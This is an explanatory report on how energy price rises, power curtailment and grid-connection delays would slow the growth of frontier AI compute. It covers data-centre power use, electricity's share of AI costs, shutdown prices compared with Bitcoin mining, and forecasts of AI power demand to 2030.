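# How energy supply shocks would change the pace of frontier AI

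## What counts as an energy shock, and what does frontier AI use energy for?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind. The models run on specialised chips, which companies install in data centres by the hundred thousand. The largest data centres draw as much electricity as a small city.

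An energy supply shock is a sudden or lasting loss of supply. For example, war can close a sea route that gas tankers use, a cold week can leave a grid short of generating capacity, and a fast-growing region can run out of power-line capacity for new customers. How much a shock slows AI depends on the kind of loss, how long it lasts, and what AI companies were using the electricity for.

### Power and energy in one data centre

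Power is the rate at which something uses energy. A data centre that draws one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, uses one gigawatt-hour (GWh) of energy in an hour, 24 GWh in a day, and 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), in a year of constant running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* equates this to the usage of around a million American homes. Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on the AI industry and has produced many of the best public estimates in this field.

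Power and energy can run short separately. On a freezing evening, a grid may lack power for three hours despite having plenty of fuel in store. A country that has lost its gas imports may lack energy for months.

A data centre gets its electricity from the grid or from on-site generators, usually gas turbines. Transformers lower the voltage, and cables carry the current to racks of servers, each rack about the size of a refrigerator. The AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do the calculations. They are surrounded by ordinary processors, storage and the switches that link the servers. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so coolant flows through metal plates on the servers and passes the heat to water, which releases it outdoors.

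Epoch AI estimated what each of these uses takes when a site runs at its peak. For every watt that the GPUs draw, the complete servers draw 1.53 watts. Switches and other computing equipment multiply that figure by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it again by 1.4. The product is 2.44, so the chips get about 41% of the power that enters the site. For the one-gigawatt example, in rounded megawatts (thousandths of a gigawatt), the division looks like this:

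| Use | Power at peak |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 410 MW |
| Rest of the servers | 215 MW |
| Switches and other computing equipment | 90 MW |
| Cooling, lighting and losses | 285 MW |

These shares come largely from the specifications of a single Nvidia system, and real sites vary. For example, air-cooled and water-cooled chillers differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. An operator short of power can therefore free up some through better cooling, but computing uses most of the power.

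AI data centres are also hard to supply because their power demand changes quickly. Demand from the servers repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. Batteries can smooth these swings, but without them a supply that is adequate on average may still be unusable.

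### Training, experiments and serving users

Companies use this computing, or compute, for three kinds of work. Training produces a model. According to Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations, and the final training of one such model, Grok 4, used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Experimental compute goes to the research that comes first: smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that the company never releases. Inference runs a finished model each time somebody uses it.

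Final training runs account for a small part of AI companies' spending on compute for research and development, though most public discussion of AI's energy use concerns either those runs or chatbot queries. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to final runs. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. Final runs probably account for a higher share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often when jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs.

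The division between R&D and inference is less settled. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between the two, whereas R&D had the larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and less than a third of that went on serving customers, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

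Together, the OpenAI figures put final training runs at roughly a twentieth of the company's compute, assuming the 2024 ratio still held in 2025. A company that lost a tenth of its power could then, in principle, spare its next model's training run and cut other work instead. Companies already shift work in this way. Anthropic, for example, schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). But a large run needs many chips together, so an outage at the site hosting it could stop the run even if the company had enough compute overall. Cutting experiments to protect the current run may also hold back the company's models a year later, because researchers use experiments to find improvements for later models.

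### How much power AI has now

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW to run all at once. That is close to the peak demand of New York State (31 GW) and well above that of the Netherlands (19 GW). Epoch AI estimated this by counting the chips the main manufacturers had sold, adding up their maximum rated power, and multiplying the total by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and other overhead.

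The result is a maximum capacity. Actual use was lower because chips seldom all run at full power and some of those sold had not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. Only 12 to 16 million of these H100 equivalents were in operation, depending on how long installation takes.

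There is no equally careful count for 2026. Ostrovsky wrote in July of "tens of gigawatts" and said that the power requirements of data centres have roughly doubled every year. One more year at that rate would give about 60 GW at the end of 2026. The growth of computing capacity gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year. Dividing 2.6 by 1.4 gives growth in power of about 1.9 times, which would bring the total to about 55 GW. Both estimates are rough extrapolations, but they suggest that the 30 GW figure is well out of date.

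This is still a small share of the world's electricity. Data centres of all kinds, not just those used for AI, consumed 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to an IEA figure repeated in EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten* (2026). By the IEA's count, they used 485 TWh in 2025, equivalent to a constant draw of about 55 GW. That was 17% more than the year before, while consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. The agency expects the total to roughly double by 2030.

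The frontier companies use only part of the AI share. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, probably under half of the chips in operation. The rest served other AI developers, social media recommendation systems and other uses. OpenAI's own data centres came to 1.9 GW. When energy is scarce, the richest AI companies might outbid others for computing they do not yet use, so a loss of compute worldwide need not mean an equal loss at the frontier. But the share used by others is shrinking, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing faster than the industry as a whole.

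### Three forms of shock

In the mildest energy shock, electricity remains available but costs more. In the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern United States, wholesale electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026 were 76% higher than a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise to the data-centre buildout. This was therefore not purely a supply shock, because the AI industry was partly driving up its own electricity bill. The higher bill matters less to AI companies than one might expect, because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing compared with chips.

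When supply is missing, a data centre operator cannot get the power at any ordinary price for some hours or months. A grid operator may impose curtailment, a temporary cut in the power a user can draw. Fuel for an on-site plant may also fail to arrive, so the loss of a shipping route for liquefied natural gas (LNG) could directly affect a data centre.

The third form is a delay in new supply. Existing power isn't interrupted, but power that a developer expected one year arrives the next. This stretches the everyday meaning of "shock", but it matters for AI because companies build data centres so quickly. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, so if the grid connection takes longer than construction, it determines when the chips can start running. Developers in the United States have responded with on-site gas generation, according to the IEA, but orders for gas turbines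 jumped by 70% in 2025, so developers face a wait for those too.

An energy crisis could slow AI by causing a recession, even if every data centre had all the power it needed. The IEA notes that data-centre investment has outgrown what companies can pay for from their own funds, and that the pace of building now depends on financial conditions and investor sentiment.

### Chips already running and chips still to come

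An energy shock can switch off chips that are already in use or delay the arrival of new ones. Delays usually do more harm because the industry is growing so fast.

If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, a grid emergency that shuts down a tenth of all chips for a month removes less than 1% of a year's computing and has no lasting effect. If instead no chip loses power but every new data centre opens three months late, capacity from then on is about 21% below what it would have been. With a six-month delay the gap is 38%. In either case, it lasts until builders make up the lost time. Delays have such a large effect because, at this rate of growth, more than 60% of the chips in service are less than a year old. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* makes the same point about the real stock, most of which would consist of the last two years' shipments even if chips never wore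 out.

The two effects also come from different kinds of shock. Once a company has paid for its chips, it has a strong reason to keep running them even when electricity is temporarily expensive. Curtailment does stop them, but seldom for long. Connection delays slow growth without affecting chips already in use. A very long loss of fuel could both stop existing chips and slow growth.

Growth can also slow without stopping. If companies merely held their spending on chips level, the stock of chips would keep growing for years because each year's purchases add to chips that still work, according to Epoch AI. Growth in quarterly additions of computing capacity has already slowed without an energy crisis, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

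### What "pace" means

The pace of frontier AI can mean how fast compute grows or when new capabilities arrive. Compute growth is easier to observe. Epoch AI estimates that compute for training frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold.

More power allows more compute, but compute can grow faster than power because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI roughly tripled its power capacity in 2025 and got about four times the compute. If the supply of power to AI stopped growing, compute would still grow, though much more slowly, because companies could replace old chips with new ones. At the recent rate of chip improvement, this would give them something like 40% more compute a year in the long run.

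Most people care about when a capability arrives, such as the year in which a model can first do a month of a programmer's work unaided. A delay in adding compute affects that date differently from a drop in compute's growth rate. If every new data centre opens six months late, compute reaches each level six months late. If growth falls from 2.6-fold a year to 2-fold, the lag keeps widening. The level of compute that would have arrived after three years now takes a little over four, and later levels are delayed further. Neither calculation gives the date of a capability, because developers also find methods that reach the same result with less compute. This algorithmic progress can continue while the stock of chips stays the same, though it also requires compute for experiments.

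The weakest step in the reasoning from energy to AI is how closely capability depends on compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) states that compute scaling "has driven much of the progress in AI so far", which leaves room for other causes. Anthropic's prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), says the company's ability to develop and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Because a prospectus is partly meant to warn investors of everything that might go wrong, this wording doesn't show how strong the dependence is. The company's commitments to at least $542 billion of future spending are better evidence of what it believes.

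An energy shock could affect AI safety by reducing or delaying the supply of electricity, which would reduce compute and so delay new capabilities. Companies can absorb part of the shock at each step. They can pay more for power, take computing from less profitable users, serve fewer customers to keep their research going, or find a method that needs less compute. The effect on safety could be good or bad. A delay gives safety researchers and governments more time, but it may also deprive safety research of compute, and it may leave a compute overhang, which is unused room to scale up quickly once the restriction ends.

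## How high would electricity prices have to rise to slow AI?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so its price can rise a lot before AI slows much. At a typical American AI data centre, doubling the price of electricity would add about 7% to the total cost. Switching off running chips would make sense only if electricity cost many times what it does now. Price matters more for data centres not yet built, especially where power is already expensive or the builder expects a small profit.

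### Two calculations

Suppose a company spends $100 on computing, of which $7 goes on electricity. If the price of electricity rises by half, the company pays another $3.50 for the same computing, so its total cost rises by 3.5%. In general:

rise in total cost = cost share of electricity × rise in the price of electricity

This holds if the company keeps using the same amount of electricity. If it can use less, for example through better cooling, the true rise is smaller.

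Higher costs slow AI to the extent that companies buy less computing. A company with a fixed budget that faces 7% higher costs can buy about 6.5% less. If its computing would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, like the industry's, this sets it back about 26 days. The delay doesn't grow unless the price keeps rising. By the same calculation, if electricity permanently cost ten times as much, the delay would be about six months. The delays would be longer if companies cut their computing by more than the higher costs required, as they might if lenders lost confidence in them.

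Switching off a running data centre is a different decision, because stopping doesn't recover the money already spent on it. The owner does better to keep running as long as the computing earns more than the electricity costs. The shutdown price is the electricity price at which that stops being true:

shutdown price = (revenue per hour − other costs that stopping would save) ÷ electricity used per hour

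The other costs, such as maintenance, are small for AI data centres, and the estimates below leave them out. This makes the shutdown prices slightly too high.

### A rented chip, a leased site and a training run

An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), and rents for roughly $2 an hour, or over $15,000 a year. Electricity is 6% or 7% of the rent, so electricity prices would have to rise about fifteenfold before the owner would be better off switching the chip off.

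Anthropic rents computing on a much larger scale from SpaceX, at the Colossus complex in Tennessee. Crooks reports in *AI companies seek solutions to avoid raising electricity prices* that it pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity that uses 300 MW, and estimates that the power costs no more than about 5% of that price. This limit is cautious, because 300 MW of continuous use comes to 219 GWh a month, and electricity would have to cost about 29 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) for the share to reach 5%. At 8.34 cents, the average price that Epoch AI uses for American data centres, the share would be 1.5%. Colossus uses relatively expensive power from gas turbines, but even at 15 cents the share would be under 3%.

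But the lease may cover more than 300 MW. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's stock-market filing, which describes the capacity as spread across Colossus and the newer Colossus II. Market rents also suggest a higher figure. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a new 100 MW data centre earns nearly $200 million a month once fully running. At that rate, $1.25 billion would pay for more than 600 MW. Doubling the power would double the electricity share to about 3% at the average American price.

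Electricity's estimated share of the cost was higher for Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 GWh of electricity, and cost $490 million. To get the energy figure, it assumed that each chip drew an average of three quarters of its 700-watt maximum, then multiplied by 2.03 for the other computing equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses. At its assumed price of 8 to 20 cents per kWh, the electricity would have cost $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of the total.

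The shares differ mainly because the computing done with each kilowatt-hour is worth a different amount in each case. The Grok 4 estimate implies about $1.60 of computing per kWh, close to the figure for a rented H100. The Colossus lease implies $5.70, or about half that if the lease covers 600 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, and Anthropic signed the lease in May 2026, when computing was scarce. The top of the Grok 4 range is also higher because the range includes electricity at 20 cents per kWh.

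### Why published shares run from 2% to 60%

The best-known estimate of energy's share of AI costs is now mostly of historical interest because it covers no models released after 2023. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) put energy at 2–6% of the cost of developing four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff's pay and equity made up 29–49% of that cost. For the final training runs of a larger set of models, energy averaged 9% of the combined cost of hardware and energy. The 9% figure is more useful here because an energy shock changes the cost of computing but not salaries.

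A newer model from Epoch AI covers a data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, all Nvidia GB200 systems, which costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average and that cooling and losses add 14% to its electricity use. The site would therefore use about 7,100 GWh a year. At 8.34 cents per kWh, that electricity would cost about $590 million, or 7% of the annual cost of owning and running the site.

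The total annual cost depends more on how long the chips last than on the price of power. If the owner has to replace the computing equipment after three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion and electricity's share falls below 5%. If the equipment lasts seven years, the cost is $7 billion and the share is over 8%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report a roughly similar estimate from the investment firm New Street Research, in which the yearly depreciation of chips and servers is about seven times the electricity bill.

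Trade publications often give a far higher share. Capacity, for example, reports that energy typically makes up "up to 60 per cent" of a data centre's operating costs, and credits the figure to the industry association TechUK. Electricity can be 60% of operating costs and 7% of total costs in the same data centre, because operating costs exclude the purchase of the chips, servers and building. If the $590 million in Epoch AI's example were 60% of operating costs, operating costs would be about $1 billion a year, and the other $7.5 billion would be capital. The 60% figure is useful to a landlord whose tenants bring their own servers, but it is a poor guide to the cost of computing.

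An energy shock could also raise the price of power equipment, which could add more to costs than the rise in electricity prices. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, by the investment firm Bernstein, puts generators and turbines at about 6% of a data centre's capital cost, transformers at 5% and backup power units at 4%. If a rush for on-site power doubled the price of all three, the capital cost would rise by about 15%.

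Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) calculate in *Photons = Tokens* that American AI's electricity bill would be roughly $23 billion in 2028, assuming electricity use at the top of the forecast range and a price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price would add $23 billion a year. The biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The extra bill would be noticeable, but it is about the size of an ordinary revision to these companies' spending plans.

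### Bitcoin miners do switch off

Bitcoin mining also fills large buildings with specialised chips, but electricity dominates its costs. Mining machines guess at a numerical puzzle, and the network pays out new coins on a fixed schedule however many machines take part. When mining is profitable, more machines join and each one earns less, until the least efficient earn barely enough to pay for their electricity.

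Miners have little room to absorb higher electricity prices. Between mid-2024 and autumn 2025, a miner making 10^15 guesses a second earned roughly $50 a day. Recent machines use about 420 kWh a day at that rate, so their shutdown price is 12 cents per kWh. Older machines that use 720 kWh have a shutdown price of 7 cents. The table compares these figures with those for AI. Each multiple is the shutdown price divided by the American average of 8.34 cents, so a machine with a multiple below one already loses money at the average price.

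| Computing | Shutdown price per kWh | Multiple of the US average |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus lease, if it covers 300 MW | $5.70 | 68 |
| New 100 MW AI site earning $200 million a month | $2.70 | 33 |
| H100 at $2 an hour | $1.60 | 19 |
| The same 100 MW site earning $50 million a month | $0.68 | 8 |
| Recent Bitcoin machine | $0.12 | 1.4 |
| Older Bitcoin machine | $0.07 | 0.8 |

The H100's multiple is higher here than the earlier fifteenfold rise because this calculation uses the electricity consumption from the Grok 4 estimate and assumes the chip always has a customer.

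Bitcoin miners behave roughly as one would expect at these prices. During a Texas heatwave in August 2023, the mining company Riot Platforms earned $31.7 million in credits for cutting its power use at peak times. The bitcoin it mined that month was worth about $9 million. Several mining companies have since converted sites to AI, which earns far more from the same grid connection.

During the winter storm of February 2021, the wholesale price of electricity in Texas stayed at $9 per kWh for several days. An AI data centre buying at that price would have been better off shutting down, if it could do so safely, but one with a fixed-price contract would not have paid the higher price. Annual average prices have never come close to that level.

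The shutdown price also falls as chips age. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the monthly revenue of a 100 MW site to drop from nearly $200 million to possibly tens of millions before the owner replaces the chips. The table uses $50 million as an example. At $20 million a month, the shutdown price would be about 27 cents, close to what British industry pays for electricity. If prices rose severely and stayed high, owners would therefore first shut down old chips in countries where electricity is expensive. Frontier training would be little affected because it runs mostly on recent chips, but companies would have less old hardware for experiments and serving users.

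### Where the price does bite

A much smaller rise in electricity prices can stop a planned data centre than one already running, because the company can still cancel it if the expected revenue won't cover the chips and the building as well as the electricity. Epoch AI judges that a 10–20% rise in total cost could be enough to stop some projects in Europe and Asia. If electricity makes up 7% of the total, its price would have to reach 2.4 to 3.9 times its starting level to raise costs that much. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 had raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70% by April. Even if electricity prices had risen just as much, the total cost of a data centre with that 7% share would have risen by only 5%.

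Electricity makes up a larger share of a data centre's cost where power is already expensive. British industrial electricity prices are about three times American ones, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If Epoch AI's cost model uses the British price and everything else stays the same, electricity rises from 7% of the total cost to 18%, and the data centre costs 14% more than in the United States. Doubling the British electricity price would raise that higher total by another 18%.

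OpenAI gave energy costs as one reason for pausing its British data centre project, Stargate UK, in April 2026. It said it would go ahead when "regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). This is probably the clearest case of electricity prices stopping a frontier company from building, but it is weak evidence for a large effect. OpenAI was also limiting its spending before a stock-market listing, and The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) cites a dispute over copyright rules as another factor. The project was also small. It would have started with 8,000 GPUs and might have grown to 31,000, whereas OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was already running an estimated 100,000 newer chips in December 2025.

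A company can also respond to high prices in one country by building in another. This takes time and may mean competing for scarce sites, but it limits how much a regional price shock reduces the world's supply of computing. Expensive electricity doesn't always make a location uncompetitive, either. Energy costs are higher in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, yet GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that the total cost of a 100 MW data centre was similar in the two countries.

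How large a rise in electricity prices a project can absorb depends mainly on what its computing sells for. At May 2026 rents for computing, a new 100 MW site would bring in about $2.4 billion in its first full year. Epoch AI's cost model implies that such a site costs about $850 million a year to own and run. Revenue falls as the chips age, so the lifetime margin is smaller than this suggests, but a project that could charge those rents would have survived almost any plausible electricity price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that doubling the American electricity price would take $441 million off the site's lifetime value of roughly $10 billion, less than a one-year delay in opening would. A 5% change in revenue moves that value by about 8.5%, so 2.6% more revenue would make up for the doubled electricity price.

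Cloud companies would struggle to absorb higher electricity prices if the rents they charge for AI chips fell. Suppose a company has costs of $90 for every $100 of revenue, and electricity makes up 7% of those costs. If the price of electricity doubled, costs would rise by $6.30, or 7%, and profit would fall by nearly two thirds, from $10 to $3.70. The neoclouds, smaller firms that rent out AI chips, are the most likely to be in this position. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, counts more than 150 of them and argues that their weak credit and high cost of capital mean "a single rate hike can kill a project". An energy shock that also raised interest rates would increase both their electricity and borrowing costs.

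Who bears a price rise, and when, depends on contracts. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European data centre operators with long-term power contracts were largely protected, while those buying at short-term prices suffered, according to Capacity. AI companies that rent at a fixed fee are further protected, because the landlord bears the higher cost until the contract ends. That protection can be brief, since either side can end the Colossus agreements on 90 days' notice.

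### Training and serving users

A training run earns nothing while it is under way, but its chips still have a rental value, so the electricity price that would justify shutting it down is about the same as for chips serving customers. Doubling the price of electricity would have added $25 million to $62 million to the cost of Grok 4, which is too little to make any frontier company abandon a model. Training is also easier to move to cheap power than a chatbot is, because no user is waiting for an answer. A company can train far from its customers, or pause for a few hours when power is expensive and resume from a saved copy.

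Higher electricity costs would still have to come out of the research budget. If 7% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024 ultimately paid for electricity, a doubling of the electricity price would have added about $350 million, most of what the company spent on its final training runs that year. OpenAI would probably have made up the money by running fewer experiments, so expensive power would most likely affect training by slightly slowing the search for better methods.

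Companies can pass higher electricity costs for inference on to their customers. Producing one token, a fragment of a word, takes between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours depending on the size of the model, according to Litowitz and colleagues. At the average American price, the electricity for a million tokens therefore costs between 1 and 17 cents. That is less than 2% of the price of a model that sells at $10 per million tokens, so doubling the cost of electricity would barely affect the price. Expensive electricity would raise the price of cheap, older capabilities by a larger percentage than that of the newest ones. Litowitz and colleagues report that the price of a fixed level of performance fell from $60 to 6 cents per million tokens between 2021 and late 2024. At 6 cents, electricity accounts for about 14% of the price even for a small, efficient model.

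Some estimates of electricity's share of inference costs are much higher. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes, for a calculation, that electricity is a quarter of the roughly $8 billion OpenAI spends on serving users. At 10 cents per kWh, that $2 billion would buy 20 TWh, a constant draw of 2.3 GW. This exceeds the 1.9 GW capacity of all OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025, only about half of which served users. Running that half at full power all year would cost about $830 million, or 10% of the $8 billion. The true share is probably lower, since the data centres don't always run at full power.

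More than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky, who estimates that answering a 100-word message takes about 0.6 watt-hours. At the average American price, a dollar buys the electricity for about 20,000 such messages. If a billion people each sent ten messages a day, the electricity would cost about $180 million a year, and doubling its price would add another $180 million. Because most users of free services pay nothing however much electricity costs, a company might respond to higher prices by giving them shorter answers or smaller models. But the chips that serve them are worth far more than the power they draw. Moving an H100 from free users to paying customers at $2 an hour would bring in about 19 times what switching it off would save.

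## How much power will AI need, and how reliable are the forecasts?

Forecasters agree that AI will need several times as much power in 2030 as in 2025, but their estimates are too rough to predict how large a shortage will be. In July 2026, the operator of the largest American grid found that it would be 6.8 GW short of the generating capacity it wanted for the year starting in mid-2028. By early November, after utilities lowered their forecasts for data centres, analysts thought the operator might need to buy as little as 0.6 GW to fill the gap.

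### Forecasts for 2030

The IEA expects data centres to use twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, which implies about 970 TWh, equivalent to a constant draw of about 110 GW. It expects AI's own use to triple (w.media, *Data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). Tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the rate at which electricity use grew at AI-focused sites in 2025. Future demand is uncertain, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, because models are becoming more efficient, more people are using them, and new abilities can lead to uses that take far more energy.

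EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, forecasts the power that a single frontier training run will draw. The method is a division:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in training time)

Training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI and Epoch AI assume that each year hardware will do 33–52% more computing per unit of energy and training runs will last 10–20% longer, which spreads their energy use over more time. On these assumptions, the power needed for a run would grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, slightly faster than the 2.2-fold growth of recent years. Epoch AI concludes that the largest runs will draw 4–16 GW by 2030.

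The range is wide because small differences in the growth rate compound. The largest training runs drew 100–150 MW in mid-2025. If that demand starts at 125 MW and grows 2.2 times a year, it reaches about 4 GW at the beginning of 2030. If it grows 2.9 times a year, it reaches 15 GW.

Epoch AI did not model whether anyone could supply this much power, so its figures describe what companies would want if past trends continued. It also notes that companies may respond to limits on training time by slowing the growth of compute instead of building larger clusters. Final training runs already show signs of growing more slowly than the forecast assumes. EPRI puts Grok 3, released in February 2025, at roughly 4 × 10^26 operations, whereas Ostrovsky's figure for a recent frontier model, given in July 2026, was around 10^26. The comparison is loose because Grok 3 set a record and Ostrovsky was describing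 a typical model, but if compute had grown fourfold a year, the later figure should still have been clearly higher.

A 4 GW training run could be split across several sites. Companies have synchronised training between data centres 15 to 50 miles apart, according to EPRI, and Google DeepMind has trained models across several campuses. A power shortage at one site is therefore less likely to stop a run than one might expect from the run's size.

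In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI considered it plausible that all AI computing, including inference and experiments, would need more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030, with more than 50 GW of it in the United States. They based this on chip production, company investment and other analysts' estimates. The forecast already looks low. If the world's AI chips needed 30 GW at the end of 2025, reaching 100 GW five years later would take growth of only 27% a year. At the recent pace of roughly doubling every year, AI would pass 100 GW before the end of 2027.

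Few experts are confident that pace will last. The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about the future. The report considers it plausible that progress through 2030 will continue at its current rate, accelerate dramatically, or slow, perhaps for lack of data or energy.

### Counting chips and counting requests

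Forecasters can estimate AI's power demand from the chips that manufacturers will sell or from the power that developers have asked utilities to provide. The first method is often called bottom-up and the second top-down, though some forecasters reverse the terms.

Forecasts based on chip sales avoid double counting, because each chip can run in only one place, but they don't show which grid will have to supply the power. Grid connection requests do show this, and they cover all kinds of data centres. However, a request costs little to make and may never lead to a building.

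PJM and ERCOT, two American grid operators, base their forecasts largely on requests. PJM runs the grid from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, serving 67 million people, and ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. In *Planning*, part of its 2025 annual report, PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by up to about 30 GW between 2025 and 2030. ERCOT forecast in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would add 33 GW of demand by 2031 (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, *AI for AI*, 2026).

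| Forecast | Made in | What it covers | Result | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 2026 | All data centres, worldwide | About 970 TWh in 2030 | Model of demand |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | 2025 | One large training run | 4–16 GW by 2030 | Trends in compute, efficiency and training time |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | 2025 | All AI, worldwide | Over 100 GW by 2030 | Chips and investment |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | 2025 | All AI, United States | Over 50 GW by 2030 | Chips and investment |
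| PJM | 2025 | Data centres on its grid | Up to 30 GW of growth, 2025–2030 | Requests |
| ERCOT | 2025 | Data centres and cryptocurrency in Texas | 33 GW of growth by 2031 | Requests |

Together, the two grid operators expect 63 GW of growth. Epoch AI and EPRI put American AI capacity at 5 GW in 2025, so their forecast of 50 GW implies growth of 45 GW across the whole country. Ordinary data centres and cryptocurrency explain part of the difference, and the chip-based forecast is probably too low. But developers plan to build much more than either grid operator forecasts. According to a source that Crosier and colleagues quote, Texas alone has roughly 100 GW of planned data-centre capacity, about as much as Epoch AI and EPRI expected for AI worldwide.

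Many of these plans are duplicates. A developer who doesn't know which utility can connect a site first has good reason to ask several. A report cited by RTO Insider calls this a "low barrier, low cost, low risk strategy". In the same report, a former senior director at Google said there could be five to ten times more requests than data centres being built, but this is one person's estimate and nobody has a reliable count. Developers also tend to request the maximum power a site might use and give the earliest date it might open, so even genuine requests make demand look larger and earlier than it will be.

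### From requests to a grid forecast

Each year, PJM asks utilities to report large expected changes in demand that its economic models would miss. It then judges how likely each change is and whether two utilities have counted the same project, according to the American Public Power Association.

This screening has become much stricter. PJM barely reduced the utilities' figures in its 2025 forecast, according to RTO Insider. Later that year, the utilities raised the increase they expected by 2028 from about 19 GW to 32 GW, according to a tally of their requests by the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), a state agency that represents households. Yet in January 2026, PJM lowered its forecast of peak demand for summer 2028 by 4.4 GW, or 2.6%, Power Magazine reports.

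PJM attributed its lower demand forecast partly to better vetting of data-centre requests and to new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy. It also wanted more evidence of how fast developers could build when chips, electronics and other supplies were scarce, according to E&E News' *PJM to ratchet down projected AI power demand for eastern US*. Chip supply therefore affects request-based forecasts too, once a grid operator checks them against what developers can build.

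Utility Dive reported that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies read the January cuts as "pushouts/delays, NOT weakness in demand". PJM's revisions fit that reading, because it lowered its forecast peak for 2031 by only 1.6 GW, or 0.8%. If Jefferies is right, data centres will open later than planned, which is bad news for AI companies.

In Texas, ERCOT has projected that peak demand could reach 175 GW by 2032, nearly double the record. Crosier and colleagues use a more modest figure in their model, with data centres adding 6 GW a year. This is a compromise between ERCOT's adjusted figures and those the local utilities supplied.

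A few enormous projects make up much of the total, so annual growth would be hard to predict even if everyone agreed on the average. Crosier and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to the sizes of Texas data-centre campuses, with a mean of 0.225 GW and a standard deviation of 1.54 GW. If about 26 campuses arrive at random times each year, as in their model, annual additions average 6 GW with a standard deviation of about 8 GW. Most years would add less than the average, and an occasional year would add far more.

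### How a capacity auction finds a shortfall

PJM uses its forecast to decide how much generating capacity to buy. In a capacity auction, it pays power plant owners to have their plants available in a future year, on top of what they earn by selling electricity. It also pays some large users to cut demand when supply is tight.

PJM starts with the highest demand it expects and adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. The reserve should be large enough that supply falls short on only one day in ten years, and PJM currently estimates that this requires a 20% margin. It then counts each plant at its accredited capacity, the part of its rated output that PJM expects to be available when the risk of a shortage is greatest. Owners offer capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough or reaches its price limit.

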